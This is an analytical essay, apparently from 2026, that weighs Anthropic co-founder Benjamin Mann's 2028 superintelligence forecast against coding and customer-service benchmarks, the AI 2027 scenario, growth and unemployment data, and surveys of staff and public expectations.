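*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI is mostly improving gradually across many text tasks at once, with few sudden jumps confined to narrow areas. The paper draws on over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks. But hiring is a yes-or-no decision, so if agents approach the standard in many desk jobs together, the number of jobs for which they pass the test could stay low for years and then climb quickly.

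### Software and customer service

Mann's favourite example was software, where agents now complete nearly all the tasks in some demanding benchmarks. Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, which uses automated tests to check whether an agent's code works. Working code can still be clumsy or hard to maintain.

The coding company Cognition set a higher standard in June 2026 by trying to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change, meaning accept it into the project (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading in the next version. The agent receives a real open-source project and one issue to fix. Its change must pass hidden tests and meet a maintainer's written criteria, which cover correctness, style and the project's own conventions. Opus 5 scored 53.4% on that version's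 main set of hard tasks, far below its result on SWE-Bench Pro.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in its comparison. A maintainer has to keep working with the code afterwards, so the benchmark's standard is closer to an employer's than most. But no human competes on the benchmark, and each issue is a small, ready-made piece of work. An engineer on a three-month trial would handle many issues, and would also have to decide which problems were worth fixing and discuss the solutions with colleagues.

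In October 2026 Decrypt reported, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That 88% isn't a failure rate, since junior engineers need steering too and employers still hire them. But the share of code that AI writes greatly overstates how much of the job agents do alone.

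Mann's own coding figure has the same weakness. In July 2025 he said that Claude wrote about 95% of the code on the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He also said the team was producing ten or twenty times as much code as it otherwise would. If output rose twentyfold, the remaining 5% is as much code as the team would have written without Claude. The engineers could therefore be writing as much code as before, while also directing and checking much more.

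His other example was the customer-service system that resolved 82% of enquiries without a person. A newer model, GPT-5.5, completed 98.0% of the tasks in Tau2-bench Telecom, a benchmark that simulates complicated customer-service cases. But the customer in that test is another AI model, and real customers may be angrier or more confused.

An employer can cut jobs when an agent resolves most enquiries, but this doesn't show that the agent could fill one of those jobs, because the staff still handle the harder cases. Suppose ten clerks handle 500 enquiries a day and an agent takes over 82% of them. If each of the remaining 90 takes twice as long as an ordinary enquiry, they would occupy about four clerks. The employer could manage with six fewer clerks, but would have no reason to hire the agent for the other four jobs.

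## The 2028 forecast and the economic signs Mann named

Agents are still a long way from passing hiring trials for half of all jobs. Mann's best-known prediction was about superintelligence, which would be more powerful than agents that could pass those trials. People usually cite his prediction as a single year, 2028.

### What Mann forecast

In the July 2025 interview, Rachitsky asked when superintelligence would start to take off. In the trailer that opens the episode, Mann seems to answer in one sentence that the 50th percentile for "some kind of super intelligence is now like 2028". A 50th percentile, or median, forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened.

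Mann's full answer, in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, is less definite. He said that he mostly deferred to "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at prediction, and that their date was now about 2028. He said only that even odds within "a small handful of years" seemed reasonable to him. The trailer appears to splice the two remarks together. Mann took the year from the superforecasters, but he did endorse their forecast, which he thought more accurate than people gave it credit for.

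According to the show notes in Lenny's Newsletter, Mann explains why AGI is "likely coming by 2027-2028". But Mann gave even odds, which is weaker than "likely", and he was talking about superintelligence, not AGI. The range of years came from Rachitsky, who said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was predicting AGI for about 2027 or 2028. Rachitsky later asked how to recognise superintelligence when "this date of 2027, 2028" came. Mann replied by going back to the Economic Turing Test, but he did not predict when AI would pass it.

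The same notes present a remark about unemployment as a firm prediction. The episode's title lists "20% unemployment" as a topic, the line below says it is "coming", and the list of contents says Mann believes it is "inevitable". In the interview, only Rachitsky mentioned the figure, and he attributed it to Amodei as something that might happen. Mann gave no figure of his own. He expected a lot of displacement in lower-skilled jobs and in jobs where there is little room to do the work better. He also expected people to get much more done in the short run, and said Anthropic was still hiring "super aggressively". He said he could hardly imagine capitalism in 20 years looking as it does today.

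A year later, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. The article's headline, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, went too far in the opposite direction. Amodei had warned about the years to come, so a calm labour market in mid-2026 could not prove him wrong.

### Where the year came from

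In Alan Thompson's transcript, Mann names Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from many people, as the best forecast available. This is almost certainly a transcription error, because Mann went on to say that, "ironically", the forecasters' date was now 2028, but they had not wanted to change the name because they had already bought the domain. The name "Metaculus" contains no date that would need changing.

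The remark fits *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 at ai-2027.com. *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI* (2025), which summarizes the interview from another transcript file, gives AI 2027 as his source. The only link in the show notes for his June interview on No Priors is to ai-2027.com. Thompson used speech-recognition software and then a language model to produce his transcript, and either could have introduced the wrong name.

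The correction affects how much weight the date deserves, because Metaculus combines the estimates of many people working separately, whereas five people wrote AI 2027 together. One of them, Eli Lifland, describes the scenario in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. In the scenario, AI software progress by early 2026 is 1.5 times as fast as it would be if people worked without AI. AI almost fully automates coding in early 2027, then improves itself until, about a year later, it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. An "industrial explosion" follows in 2028, as robots build more robots.

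That is a far higher standard than being worth hiring. Superintelligence could even arrive before agents passed Mann's test for half of all jobs, because many jobs need a body and the scenario's robots come later. Mann was optimistic about robots. He said the Chinese company Unitree already sold impressive humanoid robots for about $20,000, and that what they lacked was intelligence.

The title of AI 2027 also suggests more confidence than its authors had. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but they left the story largely unchanged because moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team did agree that 2027 was one of the most likely single years.

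The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, and spreads the remaining 55% thinly over later years. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is only 45%, so the median falls after 2028.

The authors later pushed their dates further back, and in January 2026 the Guardian reported that they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Someone who deferred to them then, as Mann had in 2025, would have moved the forecast back by about six years. This revision predates the advances in mathematics that led at least one prominent commentator to shorten his timeline later in 2026.

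### The evidence Mann gave himself

Mann drew on other people's forecasts, but he said the date also rested on "hard details" such as the steady improvement in AI, the easy gains still available in training, and the growth of data centres and power supply. He said any such date would have been made up ten years earlier, because nobody had scaling laws then.

Scaling laws are regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. Mann said they had held across 15 orders of magnitude, which surprised him. To keep the trend going, developers had to move from training mainly on existing text to adding much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. He compared this to the chip industry, where the important measure has shifted from how many transistors fit on a chip to how much computing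 fits in a data centre.

These trends are good evidence that models will keep improving, but not that transformative AI will arrive in a particular year. A scaling law can predict how far a model's errors will fall with more training, but not how low they must be before an employer would hire the model, let alone before it surpasses every expert. The chip comparison also shows a weakness, since a trend is easier to continue if people can change what they measure.

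The growth in resources is a stronger reason to expect superintelligence soon. Mann put the industry's capital spending at roughly $300 billion a year, doubling annually. Six more doublings would take it to about $19 trillion, nearly two-thirds of the US economy's current annual output. Spending therefore has to slow by about 2031 unless AI has made the economy much larger. If superintelligence mainly requires more resources, it is most likely to arrive while they are still growing this fast. A forecaster who sees no sign of it by the early 2030s should then expect a much longer wait. This is one reason a forecaster can think the late 2020s the most likely time and still see a large chance that superintelligence is decades away.

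### Growth above 10% a year

Mann gave Rachitsky a second way to recognise superintelligence. If world GDP began growing by more than 10% a year, he said, "something really crazy must have happened". He put current growth at about 3%.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times today's |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times |
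| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

He then wondered what life would be like if the amount of goods and services doubled every year. That is 100% annual growth, ten times his threshold. He offered it as something hard to imagine, not as a forecast.

World economic growth of 10% a year would be hard to explain without transformative AI. China came close to that rate for about three decades, but largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. The world as a whole can't grow that way because it has no richer economy to catch up with.

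This sign could come very late. Mann repeated that even after superintelligence arrives, its effects will take time to spread and will reach some parts of the world sooner than others. By his account, then, superintelligence could exist at the end of 2028 while world growth is still 3%. Fast growth would support his forecast, but slow growth could not refute it for several years, a delay that a hiring trial wouldn't have.

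### The economy so far

Neither growth nor unemployment yet shows a transformation. US unemployment was 4.1% in September 2026, according to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese-language report on a Harvard discussion between McCrory and the economist Jason Furman. A labour-market study by Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI, but it found some evidence that employers had slowed hiring of younger people in the most exposed occupations.

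McCrory's explanation at Harvard was close to Mann's point about slow institutions. He said the range of tasks that models can complete on their own doubles roughly every four to seven months, but a large company gains little until it has paid to reorganise its data so that a model can use it. From how people use current models, he estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Adding all of that to the official US growth forecasts he was discussing, which ran from 1.7% to 2.4%, would give about 4%. Furman cautioned that the parts of the economy AI cannot automate may hold back the rest.

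Korinek and colleagues, whose three scenarios for 2030 supplied some of the earlier wage figures, offer two possible interpretations of the quiet labour market. AI's effects may stay small, or the economy may be at the very beginning of an extreme change.

| US economy in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | less than half a point higher | about twice normal | 15% |
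| Workers' share of income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 0.1 point higher | within the historical range | nearly one in five cognitive workers |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Mann's 10% growth, and it covers the United States, not the world. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) puts growth in that scenario at more than seven times the current pace. Unemployment still stays below the figure in the podcast's show notes. Cognitive workers make up about 62% of the workforce, so if nearly a fifth of them are out of work, the overall rate is around 12%.

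The substantial scenario illustrates Mann's caveat. By 2030 AI can do half of all knowledge work, but with adoption lagging, growth only doubles. Such an economy could be close to passing his test for desk jobs but still be far below his growth threshold.

Besides robotics, the model leaves out another driver of AI 2027, a large speedup of research by AI. In the model, physical tasks such as laboratory work keep that speedup small, and runaway growth is impossible. Growth of 15% is therefore not an upper limit. According to Anthropic's plain-language guide, some outside economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technology.

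The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the figures for late 2026 will be weak evidence for or against Mann's forecast. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading. An unrelated economic shock could still hide the early signs.

### Who shares the forecast

Mann's expectations are not unusual at Anthropic. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked the company's staff and US adults mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap*. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

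According to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers entered the answers into Anthropic's economic model, and the median result for growth in 2030 was 17.1% for the 1,334 staff and 5.4% for the 10,980 members of the public. The typical employee's beliefs imply that US growth will pass Mann's 10% mark by 2030.

The two groups differ mainly in what they expect AI to be able to do. In both, people who expected AI to take on more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about as strong in one group as in the other. Experience may explain part of the gap. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. Anthropic's employees know the technology well, but much of their work is programming, which suits AI unusually well. People who expect AI to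 change a great deal are also more likely to join an AI company, so the employees' agreement with Mann adds little independent support.

Some people outside the company have moved towards his view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He changed his view in large part because AI had progressed so quickly in mathematics. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can check a proof. Nobody can check a paralegal's three months of work that way, so progress in mathematics is weaker evidence that agents will soon pass hiring trials.

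The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. On Patel's podcast in 2025, he had argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, so a sudden supply of artificial researchers would soon run short of computing power and progress would not explode.

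Comparing Erdil's 2040 forecast with Mann's 2028 forecast exaggerates their disagreement, because Erdil's is for full automation, a much more demanding milestone. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That milestone is much closer to Mann's, and the date is nearly the same. It is fairer to compare this chance of about 20% with Mann's 50%, although Erdil's figure covers only one route to such AI.

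Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of Mann's date, and he does not appear to have given a new date since July 2025. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann now co-leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm, and that in July 2026 he signed a letter from AI insiders to the US government. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing left him out of the group of founders who control its votes, though a spokesperson said it was still fair to call him a co-founder.
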